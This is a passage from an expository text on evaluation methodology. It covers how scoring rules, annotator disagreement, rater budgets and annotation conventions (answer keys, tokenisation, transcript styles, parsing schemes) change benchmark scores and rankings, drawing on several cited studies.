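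A margin is still centred on one correct value. Suppose a company earned $50 million in its financial year and $60 million in the calendar year, and a question about its earnings could refer to either period. A 10% margin around $50 million excludes the other correct answer. A 20% margin includes it, but also admits $41 million, which is wrong for both periods. The evaluator needs two references with a narrow margin around each, or a clearer question. Xie and colleagues make their questions clearer by always stating the period and unit.

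### Scoring against people's votes

When annotators disagree about a label, the evaluator can score an output against their votes. Let p(k) be the share of annotators who chose label k. Under expected agreement, the rule from the first section, an output of k scores p(k).

Some systems give a probability q(k) for each label instead of a single answer. The evaluator can then measure how far these probabilities are from the annotators' shares. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences:

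TV(p, q) = ½ × [|p(1) − q(1)| + |p(2) − q(2)| + …]

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives their overlap, so a higher score is better.

The table shows the average scores of four systems on the earlier example of a remark that 70% of annotators call offensive. Two never change their answer, one labels the remark "offensive" half the time, and one does so 70% of the time.

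| Scoring rule | Always "offensive" | Always "not offensive" | Half and half | 70% "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Either answer accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected agreement | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Overlap (1 − TV) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Expected agreement and overlap differ only for systems that vary their answers. A system maximizes expected agreement by always giving the most popular label. It maximizes overlap by reproducing the split between labels, and even choosing by coin flip can score higher on overlap than always giving the majority label.

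*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that measures like overlap test whether a system's probabilities match people's, not whether it makes good decisions. This matters for a moderator, who must either remove a remark or leave it up. The paper instead weights each mistake according to how much people disagree, with errors on clear cases counting for more. Expected agreement has a similar effect. Choosing the minority answer instead of the majority one loses 0.90 points when annotators split 95 to 5, but only 0.10 when they split 55 to 45.

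Total variation also ignores the order of labels, which matters on a rating scale. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict how people disagree. For rating scales, the competition used the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average number of steps each vote has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In one item, four people rated the sarcasm of the reply "hi" on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave it 1, 1, 2 and 3. A system that puts all its probability on 4 and one that puts it all on 6 both have a total variation of 1, the worst possible. Their Wasserstein distances are 2.25 and 4.25, so the nearer guess gets a better score.

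All these rules assume that a good system should match the annotators' votes. They also ignore who cast each vote. If the younger half of the raters all say yes and the older half all say no, the distribution is 50–50, the same as if everyone had flipped a coin. The competition therefore had another task, in which systems predicted each annotator's label. This can distinguish the two cases, but it works only for annotators whose earlier labels or backgrounds are known.

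### Rubrics and tests

Longer answers can rarely be scored against a list of acceptable answers. Instead, an evaluator can write a *rubric*, a set of criteria with points for each, and divide the points an answer earns by the points available. For a question about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, a rubric might give two points for warning about bleeding, one for advising the person to ask a pharmacist, and one for naming a safer painkiller. An answer that includes the warning and the advice but no safer painkiller scores 3/4, whatever its wording. The evaluator has to know in advance what a good answer should contain and how much each part is worth, so a good answer that takes an approach the evaluator didn't foresee loses points.

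It also assumes that the grader applies the criteria correctly. In DeepWeb-Bench, the language model GPT-5.5 scores each answer 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 according to a rubric. Two people also scored a sample of 200 answers. The model's agreement with them was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was above 0.90 except on answers given as a range. That is good agreement, but GPT-5.5 was also the model behind the winning system, which scored 33.4% against 31.8% for the runner-up. The sample was balanced by question type and score level but not by system, so the check doesn't rule out a small bias towards GPT-5.5's own answers.

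For code, tests can accept any working program, but only if their writer allows for more than one solution. Suppose the task is to find the shortest route between two stations, and two routes tie. A test that compares the output with one stored route will fail a correct program that returns the other. A better test checks that every step of the route is a real connection and that the total length is the minimum, so it accepts both routes without a list of them. Scoring by tests works only if the tests check everything the task requires and nothing else, which was often not the case in the coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited.

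### What leniency costs

Accepting more answers raises the expected score from random guessing. If the evaluator accepts m of an item's k options, a random guess is right with probability m/k. Accepting a second answer on a four-option question doubles that expected score from 25% to 50%. If both answers to a yes-or-no item are accepted, any guess is right, so the item can't distinguish between systems.

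Take a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no items, 300 of which accept both answers:

| | 700 clear items | All 1,000 items | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 65% | 0 |
| System A | 90% | 93% | 0.80 |
| System B | 80% | 86% | 0.60 |

The lenient items raise everyone's score and shrink A's lead from ten points to seven. To correct for guessing, the evaluator subtracts the guesser's score g from the system's score S and divides by the room that is left:

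corrected score = (S − g) / (1 − g)

This gives the same values as it would on the 700 clear items alone, where g is 50%. It makes the scale easier to read but can't recover information from the 300 items. Marking one of their two valid answers wrong would make those items separate the systems again, but only by which valid answer each system tends to give.

A system that may give several labels can also raise its score by giving more of them. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a large collection of labelled web pages, lets each annotator give a page up to two labels and counts two annotators as agreeing if they share at least one. It then applies the same correction, with g as the agreement expected by chance. It calculates g from how often each annotator gives two labels and which labels they favour, because an annotator who always gives two will overlap with others more often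 by luck.

Lenient scoring of numbers can create a similar loophole. Some reference answers in DeepWeb-Bench are ranges, and by default a system gets full credit if its range covers at least 80% of the reference range and it explains its method. The default doesn't limit the width of the system's range, so if the reference is 20 to 30, an answer of 0 to 1,000 covers all of it. Xie and colleagues can set stricter rules for individual questions, and in one example they also require the central estimate to be within two percentage points. A general solution is to divide the overlap by the total span of the two ranges, which would give the answer of 0 to 1,000 a score of 0.01.

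### Ceilings, and experts who look like guessers

Expected agreement has the opposite problem, because even the best answer loses points wherever annotators disagree. The highest possible score on a benchmark is the average, across items, of the share of annotators who chose the most common answer. With 600 unanimous items and 400 that split 70 to 30, that maximum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88%.

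A typical annotator scores lower than that. On a 70–30 item, two randomly drawn annotators agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, so an annotator's average on this benchmark would be about 83%. A system that scores 85% is therefore above the average annotator and three points below the maximum possible score. A reader who saw only "85%" would probably assume the system got 15% of the answers wrong, so anyone who uses expected agreement should print the maximum next to the score.

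*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that disagreement also lowers experts' scores when the benchmark uses a majority label. If a share p of experts backs the majority label, another expert from the same profession should match it with probability p. If experts split 60 to 40 on each of 100 items, another expert would have about one chance in 60,000 of scoring 80 or more. As the split approaches 50–50, the expert's expected score falls toward that of a coin flip.

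They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had provided the reference labels, and three others took the test. The three were right 95% of the time on findings where the five had been unanimous and 63% of the time where the five had split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

The splits also hid differences between people and models. One task was to spot medical devices on the X-ray, scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed findings and false alarms. On the unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.98, more than 0.22 above Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the three-to-two cases, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. An average over all the X-rays would make the models look much closer to the radiologists than they were on the unanimous cases.

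Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of annotator agreement. This takes little extra work and keeps every item in the benchmark. But the unanimous items are probably the easiest, so a high score on them doesn't show that a system can handle difficult ones.

### Asking for one answer or for every reasonable answer

Most annotation projects use *forced choice*, in which each rater picks one option even if two seem reasonable. This doesn't record which other options the rater would accept, which an evaluator needs to know to build a set of acceptable answers. Evaluators can instead ask raters to tick every option that could reasonably apply, which gives a *response set* for each rater.

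Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model how the two are related. Suppose half of the raters think only "yes" is reasonable, 20% think only "no" is, and 30% would accept both. If the last group picks at random under forced choice, "yes" gets 50% + 15%, or 65%. But very different groups of raters can produce the same 65%:

| Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Choose "yes" when forced | Accept "yes" | Accept "no" |
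|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 0% | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 65% | 100% | 70% |

In the top row the raters really disagree. In the bottom row everyone accepts "yes" and most would accept "no" too. The general formula adds up the contributions of all the response sets S:

P(choose k) = sum over all S of P(S) × P(pick k from S)

Forced choice measures only the left-hand side, and adding raters makes that measurement more precise. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that raters have instructions for what to do when more than one option is reasonable. A "maybe" option with clear instructions is enough to fully specify a yes-or-no task.

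They then studied how developers choose a *judge*, a language model that rates the outputs of other systems in place of people. Developers usually compare several judges' ratings with human ratings and keep the judge whose ratings agree best. If the ratings come from forced choice, two judges that rate the same answers as reasonable can still get different results, because one may output "toxic" whenever both answers seem reasonable and the other "not toxic". The comparison then partly measures which judge chooses between reasonable answers the way the human raters do.

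The experiments covered 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. The human ratings were all forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets using a parameter β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option (such as "not toxic") would also have accepted the positive one. They varied β over the range they had measured in the judges. On one task about the fluency of summaries, that range was 0.1 to 0.53.

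For each value of β, they picked a judge by each measure of agreement and tested how well it filtered out bad outputs and estimated how common bad outputs were. In the final version of the study, which has nine judges, those picked by the usual forced-choice methods did up to 31% worse than those picked by comparing response sets. In an earlier version with eight judges, Mistral Small's filtering decisions for toxicity were the most consistent with people's, but forced choice ranked it seventh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, although its consistency was 30% worse than Mistral Small's.

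The 31% loss is the largest found, not a typical one, and it depends on simulated human answers. The simulation used the same β for every item in a task, although some items invite two answers more than others. If people rarely find two answers reasonable, the usual method does less damage. *KL divergence*, another measure of the gap between two distributions, multiplies each human share by the logarithm of its ratio to the judge's share. With forced-choice data, choosing judges by KL divergence worked nearly as well as choosing them by response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. However, Leonardelli and colleagues stopped using the closely related cross-entropy in their competition because it can behave counterintuitively, so researchers haven't settled on one measure.

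An evaluator can estimate the size of the problem by collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items rated in both formats were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Response sets take raters more effort, and a hurried rater can tick everything. Asking for a one-sentence reason for each label would discourage that.

The evaluator still has to turn the raters' sets into one list. In the middle row of the table, 80% accept "yes" and 50% accept "no". A threshold of 50% puts both answers on the list, and a threshold of 60% leaves only "yes". Guerdan and colleagues would let whoever uses the ratings choose the threshold, since a company filtering toxic comments may want to remove anything that a substantial minority finds toxic.

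### Dividing a budget between items and raters

A few raters can find many of the acceptable answers, but they are too few to estimate the distribution of answers. Suppose 70% of a population would call a remark offensive. In a random sample of five raters, the majority would say it isn't offensive 16% of the time. Even a system that predicted the true 70–30 split would appear wrong, because its prediction would differ from the five raters' votes by an average total variation distance of 0.17. With fifty raters, this distance falls to about 0.05, but the same fifty ratings could have covered ten remarks with five raters each.

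In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google studied this trade-off by simulation. They fitted a statistical model to five real sets of labels and used it to generate N items with K ratings each. They also generated K responses per item from two artificial systems. System A answered like a randomly drawn rater. System B did the same, but with noise mixed in, which made up 30% of its response probabilities in the main results. A was therefore better by design, and the researchers looked for the smallest total number of ratings, N × K, at which a statistical test could detect the difference.

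The table gives that number for two metrics, with the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result in brackets:

| Labels | Accuracy against the majority | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Point of view in tweets about jobs | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
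| Job changes mentioned in tweets | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, having many items with one or two raters each usually worked best. Extra raters and responses make each majority vote more stable, which helps B as well as A because B's noise is outvoted. For total variation, the best results came from far more raters per item than the usual three to five. In Google's own summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise using more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion and say about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

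This advice needs some qualification, because a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight comments at 120 raters each. That may be enough to tell two artificial systems apart when they differ by the same kind of random noise everywhere, but eight comments can't represent the variety of insults, jokes and quotations that a real moderation system has to deal with.

Going from one rater to ten can also make things worse. In one simulation based on the toxicity labels, with 2,500 ratings and a smaller difference between the systems, the better system got the better score this often:

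| Raters per item | Items | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from ties, which are common with so few items. But even for total variation, 250 raters per item did only slightly better than one, and ten did worse than both. The results also depend on the statistical method. At the budgets in the earlier table, the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item.

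A budget of 1,000 ratings isn't always enough. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) looked at seven datasets with a metric based on the average error. The smallest sufficient budget ranged from 200 to 10,000 ratings, and for six of the seven datasets the best result used 50 or 100 ratings per item. Pandita and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't afford to check their results on newly collected ratings, and that their simulation leaves out systems that report probabilities.

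An evaluator who only needs a majority label should spend most of the labeling budget on new items. One who wants to score against the distribution of labels could have a few raters label every item and many raters label a random subset, then compute the distribution score only on that subset. This keeps the items varied and gives a reasonable estimate of how people's labels split.

### Whose votes, and how many are mistakes

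Scoring against a distribution assumes that the raters' labels contain no errors and that the raters resemble the system's users. A gold label made from the same votes isn't much safer, because a majority vote removes only isolated mistakes.

If a share e of raters answer a yes-or-no question at random, and a share p of the careful raters answer "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is (1 − e) × p + e/2. With one careless rater in ten, a unanimous "yes" appears as 95% and a 70% majority as 68%. Carelessness therefore distorts the results most on clear items, where it makes raters seem to disagree when the careful ones don't. The evaluator can estimate e by mixing in items with obvious answers, and can drop raters who miss them.

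This doesn't catch mistakes that people make in good faith. If 40% of raters believe a myth, expected agreement gives the myth 0.4 points, even if they all answered carefully. For questions of fact, the evaluator should check the answer against evidence and store the verified answer as the key. Votes are a suitable standard only when careful people still disagree about an item after seeing each other's reasons.

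The choice of raters matters most when groups differ. Suppose that 5% of American raters and 70% of Dutch raters find the Cheesehead sentence derogatory. The overall share would be 18% in a pool of 80 Americans and 20 Dutch people, but 37.5% in a pool with equal numbers. The evaluator can reweight the votes to match the system's expected users, but only with information about each rater's background. All four datasets in the 2025 competition included the annotators' age and gender, and some included other details. One team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions the most, although it warned against relying on such features. Individuals within a group still differ, and a percentage based on only a few raters from a group is a rough estimate.

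If the evaluator has no good reason to prefer one weighting, they can report a separate score for each group. A majority vote over either pool would label the sentence "not derogatory", and a Dutch company relying on that label could not tell that most Dutch raters disagreed.

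## Measuring how far a score depends on the annotation convention

Creating an answer key involves more than choosing whose votes to count. Someone also has to decide whether a title is part of a name, what happens when two annotators disagree, and whether "colour" matches "color". An evaluator can measure how much one of these choices affects the score by changing it and rescoring the same system outputs. Any change in the score must then come from the reference or the scoring rule.

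### Exchanging the reference

The evaluator needs two references for the same items, each of which a careful benchmark maker could have adopted. The next step is to save the outputs of systems A and B and score the same files against both references with the same program. If S(A, 1) is A's score against reference 1, there are three results to calculate:

- change in A's score = S(A, 1) − S(A, 2)
- change in B's score = S(B, 1) − S(B, 2)
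- change in the gap = [S(A, 1) − S(B, 1)] − [S(A, 2) − S(B, 2)]

The change in the gap between A and B is always the change in A's score minus the change in B's. If both systems lose five points, the gap and the ranking stay the same, but if only A does, the comparison depends on the reference. In the earlier example with titles in names, when the reference leaves titles out, A's score falls by 20 percentage points and B's rises by 20, so the gap changes by 40.

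These figures are exact for the items tested, but another set of similar items might give different ones. The *bootstrap* estimates how much the figures would vary. From a benchmark of n items, a computer draws n at random with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the three changes on that draw, repeats both steps thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that resampling the existing questions this way gives the same answer as collecting more questions from the same population.

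With the ten items of the title example, the 95% interval for the change in the gap is 0 to 100 percentage points. The lower end is 0 because about one draw in nine contains neither of the two contested items. With 1,000 items of the same mix, the interval is about 35 to 45 points.

Each draw must keep together an item's results for both systems and both references. Some metrics, such as BLEU, are not averages of item scores. For those, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises recomputing the whole metric on every draw.

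*Lost in the Request* (2026) warns that the bootstrap understates uncertainty when only a few items change. Suppose that changing the key gives a system credit on four more of 1,000 items and takes none away. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the change of key had no systematic effect. The bootstrap gives a p-value of about 0.04, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. An exact test, which treats each changed item as a coin toss, gives 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. Four items are too few to show that the second key generally gives the system a higher score.

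### Why the change in the gap needs its own test

If A beats B significantly under one reference but not under another, that doesn't by itself show that the reference changed the comparison. The statistician Andrew Gelman gave an example in a 2005 blog post, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*. One experiment finds an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 10. The first result is significant and the second isn't. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so chance could easily explain it.

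*Autorubric* (2026) compares two research tools, Gemini DeepResearch and OpenAI DeepResearch, on 65 questions, with language models as judges. Gemini's tool led by 0.073 when Sonnet 4.5 was the judge (p = 0.003) and by 0.039 when Gemini 3 Flash was (p = 0.219). The paper concludes that the ranking depends on the judge, but both judges put the same tool ahead, and its lead differed by only 0.034. Based on the published intervals, that difference would have a standard error of about 0.039 if the two judges' results were independent. Because the judges scored the same questions, the true standard error is probably smaller, but their results would need a correlation above 0.8 for the difference to be significant. A bootstrap of the change in the lead would test this directly.

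### Two answer keys for the same labels

*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) is the most thorough study of how scores change when one reference is exchanged for another. Its authors work at the company Centific and used a benchmark for finding personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. The benchmark has 24,939 prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. Two annotators, A and B, independently marked nearly every prompt, and the company's process turned their labels into the key it shipped. Experts also marked a sample of the prompts from scratch. For 2,628 prompts, Kulshreshtha and colleagues had both annotators' labels, the shipped key and the expert key.

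They treated A's and B's labels as if they were the outputs of two systems, and scored each against both keys. The metric was F1:

F1 = 2 × (matching passages) / (passages marked in the output + passages marked in the key)

A passage matches only if its start, end and type are the same as in the key. If the key has "Dr. Anna Berg" and the output has "Anna Berg", there is no match. If the key and the output each have four passages, and three match but the fourth has a different boundary, the output scores 2 × 3/8, or 75%. Most disagreements between the annotators were about boundaries. When both marked exactly the same passage, they chose the same type 96.7% of the time.

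These are the results for all six languages together, with 95% intervals from 2,000 bootstrap draws:

| | Shipped key | Expert key | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's labels | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 (3.23 to 6.27) |
| B's labels | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 (0.26 to 3.37) |
| A's lead | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |

A looks clearly better than B with the shipped key, but the two are level with the expert key. The interval for the gap is narrower than the one for A's score because both outputs are scored on the same items in every draw, which cancels much of the random variation. The gap changes by nearly the same amount, 2.84 points, if we compare only the boundaries and ignore the types.

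The cause was an undocumented default in the company's process. A third pass was supposed to settle disagreements between the annotators, but it skipped about a quarter of them, and in 98.7% of those cases the process kept A's labels. As a result, the shipped key was identical to A's labels on 83.4% of the prompts and to B's on 76.1%. The expert key matched each annotator's labels on about 70.5%.

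A's score against the shipped key therefore partly measured A's agreement with itself. Anyone who has kept the annotators' separate labels can check for this problem by counting how often the key exactly matches each annotator's labels.

The languages differ a great deal:

| Language | Change for A | Change for B | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 7.55 | 2.28 | 5.27 (2.64 to 8.05) |
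| Portuguese | 4.67 | 0.26 | 4.42 (2.53 to 6.45) |
| Swedish | 0.78 | −2.75 | 3.53 (0.80 to 6.58) |
| Arabic | 5.62 | 3.17 | 2.45 (−0.17 to 5.38) |
| Polish | 3.61 | 2.25 | 1.37 (−0.67 to 3.63) |
| Chinese | 7.06 | 6.04 | 1.02 (−0.87 to 2.80) |

In Chinese, both scores fall by six or seven points and the gap hardly changes. In Swedish, A's score hardly changes, which Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute to the Swedish expert key also favouring A. But B's score rises, so the gap changes more than in Chinese. An evaluator who looked only at A's score would overestimate how much the choice of key affects the comparison in Chinese and underestimate it in Swedish. After correction for fourteen tests, the change in the gap remains significant for Hindi, Portuguese and the pooled data.

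Hindi is the only language in which the order clearly reverses. A leads by 3.97 points under the shipped key and trails by 1.30 under the expert key. The data show that the key changes the comparison, but they don't show that B is better under the expert key, because the interval for the second figure runs from −4.39 to 1.55.

Small defects in the data can also reverse a ranking. Eleven duplicated prompts, nearly all Chinese, had expert labels copied from one of the annotators. One way of handling the duplicates reversed the Chinese ranking, although the affected rows were only 0.8% of the sample. Kulshreshtha and colleagues removed them.

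### The reference-sensitivity band

Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose publishing a *reference-sensitivity band* next to a benchmark's headline score. They take the larger of the two pooled changes, A's 4.95 points, and use the upper end of its interval, 6.3 points, as the band. The same calculation for B gives 3.4 points. Under the shipped key, the seven leads that A and B hold over each other range from 1.46 to 4.59 points. All seven are smaller than 6.3 points, and three are larger than 3.4.

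The band is a useful warning, but it doesn't work as a threshold for deciding which leads are real, because it measures how far one score moves and a ranking depends on the gap between two scores. A lead smaller than the band can be safe if both scores move together, as they did in Chinese, and a larger one can disappear if they move in opposite directions, as in the example with titles. The band also includes some sampling error, because it uses the top of an interval instead of the change itself. With more prompts, the 6.3 would probably shrink toward the true average change. Kulshreshtha and colleagues call the band descriptive and recommend testing the change in the gap as well.

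It is also unclear how much of the effect would remain without the self-scoring. In a repeat of the analysis on the 135 prompts where the shipped key copied neither annotator, the change in the gap was 0.10 points, with an interval from −2.81 to 2.94. That is compatible with no effect and with one almost as large as in the full sample, so the check doesn't resolve the question. Using B's smaller band doesn't remove the self-scoring problem either, because the shipped key copied B's labels on many prompts too.

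The study covers one company's process and contains no model outputs. A and B followed the same guidelines, so two models might differ more than A and B did, or in other ways. The 2.95 points are therefore good evidence that an unnoticed default can decide a close comparison, but they don't reliably predict how far model scores on another benchmark would move.

### Conventions inside the scoring program

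Readers of a score rarely see the conventions built into the code that compares outputs with references. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found one in the benchmark's original scoring program, which reported separate scores for exact and partial matches. The two scores were identical in all 24 sets of results because of how the program searched for passages.

*Tokenisation*, the splitting of a text into units for counting, is a long-standing example in translation. Suppose the reference is "the well-known singer cancelled the show" and the output is "the well-known singer cancelled her show". The version of BLEU from the earlier worked example, with sequences of one and two units, gives these scores:

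| How the program splits "well-known" | p₁ | p₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 5/6 | 3/5 | 0.71 |
| Three units: "well", "-", "known" | 7/8 | 5/7 | 0.79 |

Splitting the word creates more matches, so the score rises although the translation is no better. Matt Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points out of 100 between common ways of computing BLEU, mainly because researchers had tokenised and normalised the references differently. This is much less than the 12.9 points between two Czech references, but papers often claimed progress from even smaller gains. Post released a program, SacreBLEU, that does the tokenisation itself and prints a record of its settings. Neither way of splitting "well-known" is wrong, so what matters is using the same one for every system in a comparison.

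Regional differences in spelling and date format cause similar trouble when a program compares short answers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, replaced correct answers with equally correct ones that follow another regional convention, such as "21 April 2025" for "April 21, 2025", and scored both versions with each benchmark's own rules.

In a test of twelve pairs of original and variant answers on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, all the originals got full credit. Only a third of the variants did under exact match, and the variants averaged 77.2% under F1, which here gives credit for shared words. Changing the order of a date did not lower the F1 score because the words stayed the same, but changing a spelling lowered it by an average of 45.7 points.

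TruthfulQA has a rule that is less sensitive to such changes. It accepts an answer if the answer is more similar to a correct reference than to any incorrect one. On 33 pairs, the average BLEU similarity to the nearest correct reference fell from 97.0 to 69.2, but the share of accepted answers stayed at 97.0% because nearly all the variants were still closer to a correct reference than to any incorrect one.

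Nayeem and Rafiei used only twelve pairs, and chose them because they contained a convention that could be changed. The drop from 100% to 33.3% therefore does not estimate what a British-English system would lose on the whole of DROP. If one answer in a hundred were affected, the same rate of rejection would lower the score by about 0.7 points. Even this small effect could favour some systems over others. In each of the eleven text benchmarks that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, between 62.4% and 94.4% of the regional conventions they detected were American.

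### Accepting more than one transcript

Speech recognition also has annotation conventions, even though the speaker said one particular sequence of words. The usual metric is the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a system's transcript divided by the number of words in the reference. The person transcribing the reference may include every "um" and false start or leave them out, and this choice affects the system's error rate.

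McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, scored real systems on 16 hours of podcasts, using a verbatim transcript and a lightly edited one. They then combined the two transcripts so that a system could follow either at each point where they differed:

| System | Verbatim | Edited | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevAI, verbatim setting | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% |
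| RevAI, edited setting | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% |
| OpenAI | 11.21% | 9.62% | 5.45% |

RevAI's verbatim setting beats OpenAI's system by about three points when scored against the verbatim transcript, but loses by nearly three when scored against the edited one. When either style is accepted, all three systems score within about 0.2 points of each other. McNamara and colleagues work for Rev, which made both transcripts and two of the systems, and they acknowledge a probable small bias in its favour. Such a bias could not easily explain why the ranking reverses with the transcript style.

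Adding a second transcript reduced the error rate much more than editing the text by rule. Removing filler words, stutters and similar differences from the verbatim transcript and OpenAI's output lowered the rate from 11.21% to 9.23%, while accepting either transcript lowered it to 5.45%.

In languages without a standard spelling, scoring against one reference can make a system look very inaccurate. For *Multi-Reference WER for Evaluating ASR for Languages with No Orthographic Rules* (2015), Ali, Magdy and colleagues had five people transcribe each of 2,087 short recordings of Egyptian Arabic, in which a phrase such as "he was not" has at least four accepted spellings. Two transcribers produced identical transcripts only 2.2% of the time. Ali and colleagues aligned the system's output with all five transcripts and counted a word as correct if any of them had it in that position. They didn't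 count a missing word as an error if at least one transcriber had also left it out. The error rate fell from an average of 71.4% with one reference to 53.4% with two and 39.7% with five.

Some of that drop may come from transcribers' mistakes that happened to match the system's. When Ali and colleagues accepted a word only if at least two of the five transcripts contained it, the error rate was 50.7%. The 11-point difference comes from words that only one person wrote, which could be rare spellings or slips. The size of the drop also depends on how much the transcribers differ. In an Arabic competition described in *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017), four annotators disagreed by about 13%, and using all their transcripts reduced the error rate only from 63.2% to 58.0%.

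Choosing the best match word by word can also combine two transcripts into a sentence nobody would say, as pooling does in BLEU. McNamara and colleagues give the example "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess". They made such mixtures rarer by grouping neighbouring differences, so that a system's output had to match one transcriber's version throughout each group.

A newer method lists the acceptable spellings of each word instead of collecting whole transcripts. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro propose variants for recordings in 22 languages, and 61 native speakers corrected the lists. This took 1.2 minutes per recording, half as long as writing a new transcript. Accepting the variants reduced the average gap between Gemini and the leading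 system, Canary, from 18.1 to 11.5 points, and in Tamil from 17.4 to 4.3. Canary stayed ahead, so the convention had exaggerated a real difference here.

### Scoring only what the annotation schemes share

Accepting either answer is harder when the references are whole structures. A *dependency parser* links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, and linguists disagree about some of these links. In "arrive on Sunday", one scheme links "on" to "arrive" and "Sunday" to "on", while another links "Sunday" to "arrive" and "on" to "Sunday". A parser trained on one scheme will look bad when scored against the other.

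Tsarfaty, Nivre and Andersson, in *Evaluating Dependency Parsing* (2011), proposed scoring parsers on what the schemes have in common. They first convert every analysis into a form that records which words belong together and what role each group plays, but not the direction of the links. They then build a shared key for each sentence, which keeps only the structure that all the schemes' keys support. Finally, they count the edits needed to turn the parser's analysis into the shared key. They ignore edits that the parser's own key would also need, so a parser loses nothing for correctly following its own scheme. The score is

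1 − (remaining edits) / (size of the parser's analysis + size of the shared key)

They trained the same program, MaltParser, on two schemes that differ in cases like "on Sunday". The first two columns give the share of words with the correct link and label, and the last gives the new score:

| Scheme the parser learned | Key 1 | Key 2 | Shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1 ("on" comes first) | 0.879 | 0.602 | 0.927 |
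| Scheme 2 ("Sunday" comes first) | 0.598 | 0.864 | 0.927 |

Each parser seems far better when scored against its own key, and the first seems slightly better when each is scored against its own. The parsers do not differ significantly when both are scored against the shared key.

The new score also measures errors differently, which can change a comparison even without a shared key. Tsarfaty and colleagues report that the order of the parsers reversed for another pair of schemes. The change of metric caused that reversal, because the second parser was already ahead on the new measure, by 0.932 to 0.924, when each parser was scored against its own key. Scoring both against the shared key narrowed that lead.

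Like deleting contested items, using a shared key leaves the parts where the schemes conflict untested, so a parser can give answers there that are wrong under every scheme and lose little credit. Accepting any complete reference would catch those mistakes, but it requires a separate comparison with each scheme.

### What makes a convention legitimate

An evaluator could make almost any score look unstable by swapping in an unreasonable annotation convention, so a convention should pass four tests to count as a fair alternative.

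The rule should be documented well enough that someone outside the project could read it and reproduce the key or the score. The default that kept annotator A's labels failed this test. Scoring a third system by one trained annotator's habits is defensible, provided that the benchmark's makers say so. Many don't state even simple conventions. Of the 16 benchmarks and datasets whose documentation Nayeem and Rafiei checked, four mentioned regional conventions such as spelling or date formats, and only one did so in a form that others could inspect.

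A written annotation rule should be specific enough for a competent annotator to apply without guessing. "Leave out titles such as Dr" meets this standard, while "mark the important part of the address" leaves each annotator to decide which part is important. The evaluator can test a rule by giving it to two people who had no part in writing it and comparing their labels on a small sample. If they disagree about the cases the rule was meant to settle, the rule needs rewriting.

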